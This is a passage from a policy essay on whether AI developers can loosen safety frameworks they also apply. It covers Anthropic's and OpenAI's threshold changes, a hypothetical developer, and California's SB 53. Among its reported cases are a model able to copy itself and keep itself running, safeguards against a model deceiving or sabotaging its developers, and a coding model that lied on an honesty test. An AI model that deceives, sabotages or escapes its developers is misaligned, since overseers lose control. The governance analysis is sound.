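A company could also freeze the text, which scores zero. Joined powers score higher than that only if p is above 0.8, and separated powers do only if p is above about 0.56. Anyone who thinks most proposals are self-serving therefore has a reason to prefer either no amendments or a much better approver.

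The numbers are again only illustrative, but this time their size matters as well as their order. The next table changes one assumption at a time. The two middle columns give the average result when 70% of proposals are good.

| Assumption | Joined powers | Separate approver | Separation wins if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | −25 | 11 | 0.91 |
| Delay costs 20, not 5 | −25 | −4 | 0.82 |
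| Approver passes 50% of good changes, not 80% | −25 | 0.5 | 0.84 |
| Weakening a sound rule loses 50, not 200 | 20 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Approver passes 80% of bad changes, not 20% | −25 | −25 | 0.70 |
| Approver passes everything | −25 | −30 | Never |

Separating the power to amend the rules from the power to judge compliance keeps its advantage even if the approver of amendments is slower or stubborn. It loses that advantage if a bad change does no more harm than a good one does good, or if the approver cannot recognise a bad change. The first condition is unlikely to hold for frameworks that exist to prevent mass casualties, but a part-time board reading a technical memo could easily fail to recognise a bad change. The approver's ability to do so is therefore the most important assumption.

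The share of good proposals also falls just before a launch, because executives then have the most to gain from looser wording. It could be near 95% for most of the year and near 40% in the weeks when a change would do the most damage.

### What an approver can do without the facts

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, studied how an approver can have the right to make a decision but little effective control over it. They call the right formal authority and the control real authority. The difference between the two comes from information.

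In their model, a principal, such as a board, has formal authority over an agent, such as a management team. Both must put in effort to learn which of several possible projects are good. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. If the principal succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. Otherwise she approves whatever the agent proposes, because choosing blindly could be disastrous and his favourite will probably do her some good. The agent therefore gets his preferred project with probability (1 − E)e.

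Suppose that Norholm's executives always know what they want, so that e is 1, and that the board understands one in five proposed amendments well enough to judge it. The executives then decide the other four, even though the board votes on all five. The board passes every good change and 80% of the bad ones. If 70% of proposals are good and the delay from the vote still subtracts 5, the average result is −18, only slightly better than the −25 from joined powers.

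An ignorant board does not have to rubber-stamp amendments, though. The principal in the model rubber-stamps because she would rather have the agent's project than no project. Aghion and Tirole point out that if some projects would do her real harm and the agent can prove which ones would not, she can refuse to approve anything until he produces the proof. A board can do the same with a safety framework, since rejecting an amendment leaves the old rule in force. A board that understood one proposal in five and refused the rest would pass a fifth of the good changes and none of the bad ones, for an average result of 2. That is better than −18, but if 95% of proposals were good, the same board would average 4.5, while joined powers would average 37.5.

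Urgency makes rubber-stamping more likely. When a product will soon be obsolete, each day of checking uses up part of its useful life, so the principal checks briefly or not at all. A principal with too many agents to supervise also learns less about each. Aghion and Tirole add that an agent whose project the principal would dislike might hold it back until she has little time to examine it. A principal who knows this could treat lateness as a warning. They did not model this last idea formally, but it fits an amendment that reaches the directors nine days before a launch.

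The agent also controls some of what the principal learns. He may know something that would make her investigation easier, such as which three of thirty test results matter. In the model, he shares it only if he expects to gain more from her being informed than from getting his own way, so he withholds it when their interests differ widely. Norholm's board would therefore get the least help with amendments on which its interests differ most from the executives', even though it most needs help with those.

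A separate vote has some effect even when the voters know little. Executives who expect an occasional refusal may not submit their worst drafts, and Aghion and Tirole warn that measuring real authority by counting refusals misses this effect. A board that has approved every amendment for five years may approve whatever it receives, or managers may know what it would reject and not propose it.

### The case for leaving both powers with the executives

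The people who apply a framework are usually the first to discover its flaws. Norholm's head of safety watched the volunteer trial, knows which of the nine steps are hard, and has spent a month arguing with the testers about what counts as help. A director would need weeks to learn as much, and would learn most of it from her. If she can correct the text herself, none of that knowledge is lost in passing it to someone else.

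Executives' power to amend the rules also affects their incentive to find faults in them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent gains less from extra effort when the principal is more likely to overrule him, so he works less hard. When the principal gives him the final say, he puts more effort into learning the facts. Executives who have seen two careful proposals fail in committee may not bother to write a third, and the company would be left with rules that everyone inside knows are faulty.

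Amending rules quickly can also improve safety. In the second model, the only bad amendments were ones that weaken a sound rule, but many amendments add protection. If Norholm's engineers discover a new way around the filters, the head of safety should be able to require a test for it without waiting for the next board meeting. A delay cost of 5 is far too low for amendments like this.

The first model also supports making the rules easy to amend. A rule that nobody can amend may end up with many unwritten exceptions, whereas executives who can easily change the text have little reason to make exceptions in private. When they change the text, outsiders see the change and can criticise it or ask the company to reverse it.

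Having one person to blame also has some advantage. If Norholm's chief executive writes the rule, applies it and releases Heron, nobody else shares the responsibility for any harm Heron does. If the board must also approve, the executives can point to its consent, and the directors can say they relied on the executives' advice.

These arguments support a large role for executives in amending the framework, but most of them don't justify giving executives the final vote. The head of safety can find the fault, draft the correction and explain it to the board without having the power to approve it. Losing that power might reduce her effort, but Aghion and Tirole also set out when a principal should accept less effort from an agent. Delegation suits decisions that matter little to the principal, fields in which the principal can trust the agent, and novel work outside the principal's expertise.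 AI safety is novel, but a change to a rule about biological weapons matters a great deal to the board and the public, and the interests of managers and the public are furthest apart just before a launch.

The argument about effort applies much less to the power to judge compliance. Aghion and Tirole distinguish their model from ordinary monitoring, in which both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong, such as embezzling money or cheating on taxes, and more checking simply makes people behave better. Drafting a threshold resembles the work in their model because nobody knows in advance what the best wording will be. Checking whether Heron met the threshold is closer to monitoring, at least where the text is clear. A company could therefore check compliance strictly without discouraging anyone from proposing better rules.

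Speed is a good reason to let executives tighten the rules on their own. It is a weaker reason to let them loosen the rules, because waiting then mostly means lost revenue and a later start for a useful product. The argument from blame requires a fixed standard for judging the person responsible, but a chief executive who can rewrite the rule after seeing the test results can always make their decision comply with it.

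### What national constitutions suggest about harder amendment

In the first model, raising the cost of amendment from 20 to 120 stops the managers from amending. Researchers have tested for decades whether national constitutions that are harder to amend are amended less often, and they still disagree.

In 1994 the political scientist Donald Lutz compared the constitutions of the fifty American states and of 32 countries, and found that those with harder amendment procedures had fewer amendments. But Tsebelis reports in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (2021) that a later researcher could not successfully apply Lutz's index of amendment difficulty to new countries.

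Ginsburg and Melton (2015) challenged the finding in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, using a much larger collection of 790 current and former constitutions. None of their measures of the formal procedure had a statistically significant effect on how often a country amended its constitution, and several had estimated effects opposite to those expected. "Amendment culture", their term for shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable, predicted the rate better. They measured it by how often the country had amended its previous constitution.

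In Britain, culture protects the basic rules in place of formal procedure. The country has no entrenched written constitution, yet its politicians do not change those rules whenever it would suit them, as Contiades and Fotiadou (2016) observe in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*. If companies were like this, Norholm would gain little from adding a second signature and a lot from hiring managers who saw changing the framework as a serious step.

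Ginsburg and Melton measure culture by a country's earlier rate of amendment, but Tsebelis objects that this is just an older version of what they wanted to explain. He argues that including it in the statistics overstates its importance and understates that of everything else, including the procedure. He also faults them for mixing democracies with dictatorships, whose constitutions may not restrain anybody. Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, used separate indices of national culture for up to 128 constitutional periods in 54 countries. With these indices included, the earlier amendment rate no longer had a reliable effect.

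For his own test, Tsebelis scored the amendment procedures of 94 democracies by how many bodies had to agree and how large a majority each needed. He expected hard procedures to keep amendments rare and easy ones to allow amendments without causing them, and the data fitted. *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate* (2025) later extended his test to 103 democracies. He estimates that a country scoring 0.5 for difficulty amends its constitution in about 37% of years, and one scoring 1.5 in about 7%. The pattern was even clearer when he excluded amendments that country experts had rated insignificant.

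His test is better designed, since it separates trivial amendments from important ones and allows for countries that could easily amend but choose not to. It hardly settles the matter, because researchers disagree on how to measure how difficult a constitution is to amend. His index correlates at only 0.09 with the one Ginsburg and Melton used, so the two rank countries almost independently of each other. *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates* (2023) partly attributes the lack of a clear relationship in the literature to this problem.

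The likeliest lesson for a developer's framework is that an easy amendment procedure gives executives an opportunity to misuse their powers. Executives who can both judge compliance and amend the rules have not necessarily misused those powers, and a cautious management could run such a system well for years. But the procedure would remain just as easy if the executives were replaced or a competitor put them under new pressure.

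These studies count amendments but don't assess their quality, so they provide no evidence for or against the figures of 80% and 20% in the second model. An extra step in the amendment process can fall far short of its purpose. Greece requires parliament to consider an amendment twice, with a general election in between, so that the people have a say. But Contiades and Fotiadou report that amendments play little part in Greek elections, because people vote for the party they generally prefer. The requirement lengthens the process without giving voters much say, much as a board vote could delay Norholm's amendment without anyone examining it.

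The first model also predicts that people who cannot amend a text will reinterpret it. The standard example is the United States Constitution, which is very hard to amend. Dorf on Law's *Explaining the Rarity of Constitutional Amendments* (2015) argues that flexible interpretation by the Supreme Court has substituted for amendment. People can treat a text as fixed even when the procedure for amending it is not difficult. *Interpreting an Unamendable Text* (2018) includes the Sherman Antitrust Act and the Voting Rights Act among the laws that interpreters regard as practically unamendable, although Congress could change either by passing an ordinary law.

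One country is not enough to establish a general rule, and the causation could also be reversed, since Americans may have felt less need for amendments because their judges were flexible. Contiades and Fotiadou think it "far from clear" that harder formal amendment leads to more informal change. There is therefore less evidence that Norholm's managers would turn to interpretation than that they would amend less.

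But getting around a rule by reinterpreting it is probably easier at a company than in a country. The Supreme Court hears argument from both sides and publishes its reasons, and the people who want a particular reading cannot rule on it themselves. Norholm's head of safety could settle the meaning of "that help" in a ten-minute call with the chief executive. An outsider who counted amendments would then find none in two years and might wrongly conclude that the rules had stayed the same in practice.

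## What happened when AI developers changed rules they were applying?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed what a safety rule required of them while they were judging whether they had met it. Anthropic rewrote its policy and published a reason. In the best-documented dispute over OpenAI's framework, the company left the text unchanged and announced what it had meant by it. Outsiders can compare the published texts, but they rarely see the drafts and mostly rely on the companies for test results.

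### A deadline missed by three days

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed no more than three months between evaluations. In October 2024, alongside version 2.0, Anthropic published the lapses it had found in its first year under the policy, including that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. Version 2.0 extended the limit to six months.

Anthropic said the delay had given its staff time to improve elicitation, the techniques used to get a model's best performance so that a test doesn't underestimate it. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which also covers earlier versions, the company adds that the three-month cycle had led teams to test often at the expense of testing well. That is a fair point, because testing on schedule doesn't help if the test misses what a model can do. A fourfold increase in effective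 compute, a measure of computing power that also counts better algorithms, would still trigger an evaluation before the new six-month limit. But Anthropic added three months to the cycle when an extra week would have covered the lapse.

Another lapse concerned the tests of whether a model could work on its own. Anthropic's evaluators replaced the placeholder tasks listed in the old policy with tasks they thought were better. The policy was ambiguous about whether the company had to amend the text before doing so. Staff acted on the more convenient reading, that it did not, and version 2.0 then resolved the ambiguity.

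Anthropic also admitted that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, and that its tests in one domain could not establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy called for. It began tracking the gaps in elicitation, and it replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates because it did not think the science could support a precise figure. So for three of the four lapses, the remedy included a change to the rule.

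A larger change in the same version was unrelated to a missed deadline. Version 1.0 required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and keep itself running, but version 2.0 required only more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic no longer thought that the ability, at the level it had first chosen, was dangerous enough to need the stronger safeguards. The company also added a threshold for AI that can significantly speed up AI development.

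Anthropic itself judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and it named no outsider who agreed. But nobody outside the company would have known about the three days if Anthropic had not disclosed them.

### One threshold, worded three ways

Anthropic's most closely watched amendments of 2026 concern its threshold for automated AI research. The company wants the threshold to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more. New models would arrive faster and faster, leaving people less time to check each one.

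An earlier threshold of this kind was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but admitted that ruling it out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one, the ability to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. If a model had crossed the old threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had contained the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Version 3.0 kept a form of this duty by requiring every Risk Report to cover that risk.

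Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that the old thresholds put the people applying them under "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". But Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks broken safety promises, draws a harsher conclusion.

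Anthropic then changed the new threshold twice in under five months. The table compares its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and version 3.4.

| Version | What has to double | Compared with what | What the trend has to promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 24 February | AI progress, or possibly researchers' productivity | Progress from 2018 to 2024 | Nothing further |
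| 3.1, 2 April | Overall AI progress, observed or expected | The pace expected without significant help from AI | Even greater acceleration "could" follow |
| 3.4, 8 July | Overall AI progress, observed or expected | The pace expected without that help, and the fastest sustained pace seen before it | Even greater acceleration "seems likely" |

Doubling the pace of AI progress is a demanding test because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain, which the threshold requires in one year.

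The April version resolved the ambiguity about productivity by choosing the reading that was harder to meet, but it also made the threshold easier to meet in two ways. Anthropic would also cross the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, and it could count a doubling that it expected but that had not yet happened. Anthropic presented the edit as a clarification, but acknowledged in the changelog that it had made "some substantive changes" to bring the text closer to what it had intended.

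With the July version, Anthropic answered a question that had come up in discussion. Suppose AI progress ran at 10 points a year before AI tools mattered. Research has since become harder for humans, and progress would have slowed to 5 points a year without the tools, but the tools keep it at 10. The company has arguably crossed the threshold in the April text, because progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI. It hasn't crossed the threshold in the July text, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic argued that such a trend might continue without runaway acceleration.

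That reasoning is defensible, and the July text partly restores the February version, which also compared progress with the past. But the July text only adds conditions to the April text, so the amendment made the threshold harder to cross.

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to respond with ambitious security research, complete logs of its critical AI development work and closer study of how its models behave. The threshold's definition also helps determine when Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report, and it affects the company's promise to delay development, if necessary, when it has a clear lead over every competitor. Changing a few words about the pace of research can therefore alter several other duties.

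### Did the July wording decide the August finding?

The July version took effect about five weeks before Anthropic published its August Risk Report. SiliconANGLE reported that the company found it had not yet doubled the pace of progress, but was less confident of this than before. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company's clearest tests had saturated, meaning they no longer registered improvements. In the Risk Report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

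The amendment only added conditions, so it could have changed the August finding only if Anthropic had already met the April test. The public figures suggest that Anthropic had not. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that quotes the report, gives Anthropic's estimate as an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". If AI progress would otherwise have continued at its old pace, that estimate falls short of the test under both wordings.

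METR found that the margin was much thinner than the public report suggested. It reviewed the unredacted version and concluded on 5 November that figures in it implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

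At 1.97, the choice of baseline could decide whether Anthropic had reached a doubling. The figure may compare Anthropic's progress with its pace before AI helped. If so, and if progress without AI would have slowed by just 1.5% from that pace, Anthropic would have reached a doubling under the April comparison but not under the July one. If other causes had instead raised the pace, Anthropic would have fallen short under both comparisons, and by more under the April one. Anthropic gave some support to both possibilities. It was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the speedup of 2025, but it also believed that AI had become a key reason the faster pace continued.

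The wording therefore probably did not decide the finding, but the public evidence does not rule that out. The timing does not reveal a motive either, because staff preparing a report are likely to notice a badly drafted threshold, and executives involved in preparing it are also likely to know which draft would suit them. Anthropic could settle whether the wording decided the finding by publishing what it would have concluded in August under the April text.

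### From METR's review to the share prospectus

METR (2026) had already published a review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report in May 2026. It said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines described in an updated review. For the more extensive work it published in November, METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed Anthropic's staff.

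According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's main capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, and that overall progress was about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3.

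These figures do not clearly put Anthropic over the threshold. If progress has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the extra speed, progress without AI would run at 1.2 times the old pace, and the actual pace is only about 1.7 times that. At the top of METR's range, the same calculation gives 2.1. This arithmetic is rough, since the contributions may not simply add. But it suggests that by October the harder test to meet was the comparison with the pace expected without AI, which had been in the policy since April. Anthropic had roughly met the test it added in July.

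People who knew the evidence still disagreed. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold, based on her reading of the policy and her colleagues' report.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion on 10 November, in an amendment to the prospectus for its share sale. A week earlier it had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It now said it had done so, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on observations of current ones. On 9 November, in the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is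 heading.

The determination depended on the word "expect", which Anthropic had added in April. There is a good safety reason for that choice, because test scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has taken place, and a company that waits for them will react late. But forecasts are much harder for outsiders to check than test scores, and Anthropic redacted METR's discussion of its forecasts for future models. Zinner, writing two days after the filing, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

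METR complained that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which left the public relying on METR's judgment more than METR thought ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who was by then its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), defended the decision in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He may well be right about that, but as RSO, he also helps to propose the threshold's wording and to approve the reports that apply it.

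The finding also raises the new question of whether Anthropic must get outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report. Anthropic has crossed the threshold because of models it has not yet built, so it could argue that no existing model triggers this requirement. It has not said that it reads the policy this way, and told investors only that it was still "evaluating the implications".

### A weapons threshold with a shorter explanation

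Anthropic changed another threshold on 26 May 2026, and this change in wording may have mattered more. The old text covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, make chemical or biological weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The new text covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, who may number only in the hundreds worldwide.

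The Next Web reports that Anthropic concluded in August that its models might give relevant threat actors significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. This does not show that the models would have met the old one. "Significant uplift" resembles the old threshold's phrase "significantly help", but the amendment also lowered the amount of harm required, from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it or worse. A model could therefore meet the old condition about help without meeting the old condition about harm.

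Anthropic said the new text would "better track the threat model of concern". It gave much fuller reasons for the July change to the research threshold. Readers can see that the weapons threshold moved, but not what Anthropic had learned that justified moving it.

### Amendments that added checks

Some of Anthropic's amendments made its executives easier to check. Version 3.2, of 29 April 2026, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) its say over outside reviews of Risk Reports, including the right to demand one. Under the policy's procedure, the chief executive and the RSO must have proposed this change to the board themselves, even though it let the LTBT order outside reviews of their own work. They would not have done so if they used the power to amend only to make their lives easier.

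The LTBT had not asked for such a review by the time of the August report, according to The Next Web. METR's reviewers came in at Anthropic's invitation. The LTBT's power to ask for a review may still make executives more careful even if it goes unused, but a company can stop inviting reviewers.

A single amendment can also tighten some rules and loosen others. The July version required Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report, at least in general terms, which the company had already done in its previous report. It also cut the guaranteed readership of the complete report from all staff with regular clearance to the present minimum of 200 employees. The others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that the company was growing and that some information was too sensitive to share so widely. That is probably true, but the change also means that fewer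 people can notice a bad decision.

### OpenAI explains what it meant

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

OpenAI had prepared safeguards against people who might misuse the model. The dispute was about safeguards against the model itself deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work while OpenAI's staff used it. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous. The wording could suggest that any internal use of a High cyber model required these safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range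 autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, and it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had this.

The choice of reading mattered because, by its own account, OpenAI had not put in place what the stricter reading would have required. It was monitoring internal use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal use.

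The narrower reading also depended on long-range autonomy, but OpenAI had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes. The evidence in the system card is mixed. The model solved none of the challenges in an outside laboratory's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. But OpenAI thought the model's results in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours.

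*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore the California law on such frameworks. The group argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, and that if the rule was unclear, the company should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. A spokesperson said the model had gone through the full testing and governance process, and that experts, including the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), had confirmed that it lacked long-range autonomy.

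That answer covers the finding about the model but not who decided what the framework meant. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and the AI safety writer Steven Adler also concluded that the wording was clear. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No public finding appears to have followed.

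OpenAI promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework, but more than nine months later it had apparently not published a new version. During that time, anyone who read only the framework would have seen the old wording, with no sign of how the company now interpreted it.

A similar dispute arose in July 2026 after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quoted Calvin and the founder of the Midas Project, who both thought that on a plain reading the models had met the definition of Critical. The framework does not require OpenAI to answer such critics.

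Rules with precise numbers can still lead to this kind of dispute, because a developer can argue about which models they cover. By Gallagher's account, xAI adopted a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test. The figure was not in doubt, but xAI argued that the rule did not apply to a model made for coding.

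### Telling learning from escape

The text of an amendment rarely shows whether it corrects a bad rule or frees a company from a good one. Four questions can help distinguish the two. Does the change make it easier for the company to go ahead? Did the company already know the results when it made the change? Did it publish the old text, the new text, the reason and the case that prompted the change? Did somebody with no stake in the decision accept the change before the company relied on it?

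| Change | Direction | Timing | Disclosure | Outside agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluation interval, October 2024 | Looser | After a missed deadline | Full, including the lapse | None reported |
| Anthropic's research threshold, April 2026 | Mixed | After readers noticed an ambiguity | Both texts and a reason | None reported |
| The LTBT's power over outside reviews, April 2026 | Stricter | No pending decision known | Both texts, but little reasoning | None reported |
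| Anthropic's weapons threshold, May 2026 | Mixed | Under three months before the August report | Both texts and a one-line reason | None reported |
| Anthropic's research threshold, July 2026 | Looser than in April | About five weeks before the August report | Both texts and a detailed reason | None reported |
| OpenAI's reading of its framework, February 2026 | Looser than the critics' reading | At the release | A note in the system card; framework unchanged | Several outsiders disagreed |

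The last column leaves out the approval of Anthropic's board, whose directors are not outsiders in the full sense.

No single test is enough, since a company may have a good reason to loosen a rule late. But when a company loosens a rule late and no outsider supports the change, the burden of proof should be on the company to show that it has learned something.

Anthropic seems to have extended the evaluation interval in 2024 mostly because of what it had learned, rather than to escape the rule. It volunteered a breach that it could easily have hidden, and a three-day delay gave it little reason to want a weaker rule. But the delay did not by itself justify such a large extension. The LTBT's new powers don't suggest that the executives were trying to escape the rules, since those powers exposed them to more scrutiny.

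The July amendment to the research threshold does badly on direction and timing, but well on disclosure. Four months later, Anthropic announced, on the basis of a forecast, that it had crossed the threshold under the stricter conditions. A company determined to stay below the threshold would be unlikely to do that. The announcement is weaker evidence of good faith than it looks, because METR had just published its findings and Anthropic was about to sell shares, so keeping quiet would also have been risky. Still, the record as a whole fits an honest attempt to define something difficult better than an attempt to avoid crossing the threshold. The change to the weapons threshold is harder to judge because Anthropic explained so little.

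OpenAI's reading of its framework comes closest to a developer escaping its own rules. The reading favoured releasing a model, and outsiders who had read the same text disagreed with it. OpenAI did disclose the reading, but only in that model's system card, on the day of the release. This doesn't prove bad faith, since OpenAI may have meant in April 2025 what it announced in February 2026. A draft or minutes from 2025 containing the narrower reading would be strong evidence of that, but OpenAI cited none in the system card.

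## Can a developer lawfully amend its way out of a commitment?

Under California law, a large AI developer can loosen its safety framework just before releasing a model, as long as it then publishes the new text and a reason for the change. Loosening the framework after a breach does not appear to excuse the breach. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois do not specify who must approve a change, and they do not prevent whoever approves it from also judging whether the company complied. The European Union's code of practice restricts what an amended framework may contain, but it also lets the company choose who approves it.

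### What California's law requires

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, took in over $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law lists ten subjects that the framework must describe, including thresholds, safeguards, internal governance and how the company updates the framework, but sets no minimum standard for any of them.

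A company that violates its own framework may have to pay up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for that penalty. Every covered company takes in more than $1 million a day, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent, though a public lawsuit would also damage the company's reputation.

The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. It does not need a board vote or a regulator's consent, and it can use the new text immediately. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification". The company is therefore the first to judge whether a change is big enough to require a published justification.

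SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework. Companies cannot avoid this ban by staying silent, because when they release a new model they must publish a report summarising the risk assessments and other steps they took to fulfil the framework. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but there is no such exemption for breaching the framework. A company that honestly misread its framework may therefore owe a penalty for breaking it, even if its statements about compliance were exempt.

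### A breach on day 1 and an amendment on day 10

Suppose SB 53 covers Norholm, and the framework Norholm publishes under that law includes its sentence about novices. The sentence forbids release until expert testers have tried and failed to get substantial help with a biological weapon. Norholm releases Heron anyway and rewrites the sentence nine days later.

| Day | What Norholm does | What the text of SB 53 supports | What is untested |
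|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases Heron, which leaks two of nine steps, and announces that it complied | The old sentence applies, so the release is probably a breach and the announcement may be another violation | Whether two steps count as "that help" |
| 2–9 | Keeps Heron on sale | The old sentence still applies | Whether each day is a new violation |
| 10 | Changes the sentence to require "complete instructions" | Norholm may do this without outside consent | Whether the change is "material" |
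| 20 | Releases a second model that leaks two steps | The model satisfies the new sentence | Whether the new sentence counts before Norholm publishes it |
| 40 | Publishes the new text and its reasons | Norholm meets the 30-day deadline | Whether reasons that leave out Heron are misleading |

The amendment probably cannot make the day 1 release compliant. SB 53 penalizes a company for failing to comply with its "own frontier AI framework", and on day 1 Norholm's framework still contained the old sentence. The law has no provision for backdating an amendment or for curing a breach by changing the rule.

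Whether Norholm was in breach on days 2 to 9 depends on the verb in its commitment. "Release" arguably describes a single act, which was over on day 1. If the sentence had forbidden Norholm to "make available" such a model, the company would more plausibly have broken it every day until the amendment. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, so the Attorney General might claim one violation or nine, with a maximum penalty of $1 million or $9 million.

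At the time of the second release, on day 20, outsiders can still see only the old sentence. The 30-day period suggests that a change can take effect before the company publishes it. But the same clause of the law requires a company to publish its framework and comply with it, so the Attorney General could argue that a text nobody outside can read is not yet the framework, and that the second release is therefore a breach too. Either way, Norholm would be making a false statement if it announced on day 20 that the model met its published framework.

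Norholm could have avoided most of this risk by changing the sentence the day before the launch. Heron would have reached the same customers with the same flaw, but the release would have complied with the framework. People outside the company might not have seen the new rule until Heron had been on sale for 29 days. In the earlier model of the managers' choices, SB 53 means managers have more to lose from an open breach but little more to lose from an amendment, so those who want to launch have a further reason to amend first.

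The main legal risk in amending comes from the published justification. It is a statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, so the ban on misleading statements covers it. If Norholm attributed the change to new science while its internal messages were only about the launch date, the Attorney General could use those messages against it. The Attorney General might learn of them from an employee, because the law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a suspected violation to that office.

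### Who decides what the old words meant?

Norholm's managers could also say the day 10 amendment only clarified what "that help" had always meant. If they were right, there would be no breach to excuse.

SB 53 does not appoint anyone to interpret a company's framework, so the company's own officers interpret it first. If the Attorney General sued, a court would have to decide what the sentence had required on day 1. The law directs courts to read its own provisions liberally to achieve their purpose, but it gives no rule for reading a private company's framework or for how much weight the company's own view should get. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex raised much the same question.

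A company can also write its framework so that almost nothing breaches it. If Norholm's commitment had allowed release whenever the chief executive considered the remaining risk acceptable, he could have approved Heron without amending or waiving anything. A company takes on more legal risk by promising a specific test than by promising to use its judgment. Unfortunately, this gives companies a reason to make vague promises under a law meant to make safety promises more reliable.

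A company can define only some terms for itself. Norholm might rule that a preview for three hundred business customers is not a "release" under its framework. But SB 53 defines "deploy" to include making a model available to a third party for use, so Norholm would still have to publish its report on the model.

The law also does something to keep executives from seeing complaints about themselves. Large developers must give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to report violations, and must share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, but they need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. However, the law does not require anyone independent to decide whether the complaint is correct.

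### Europe's limits on a weaker framework

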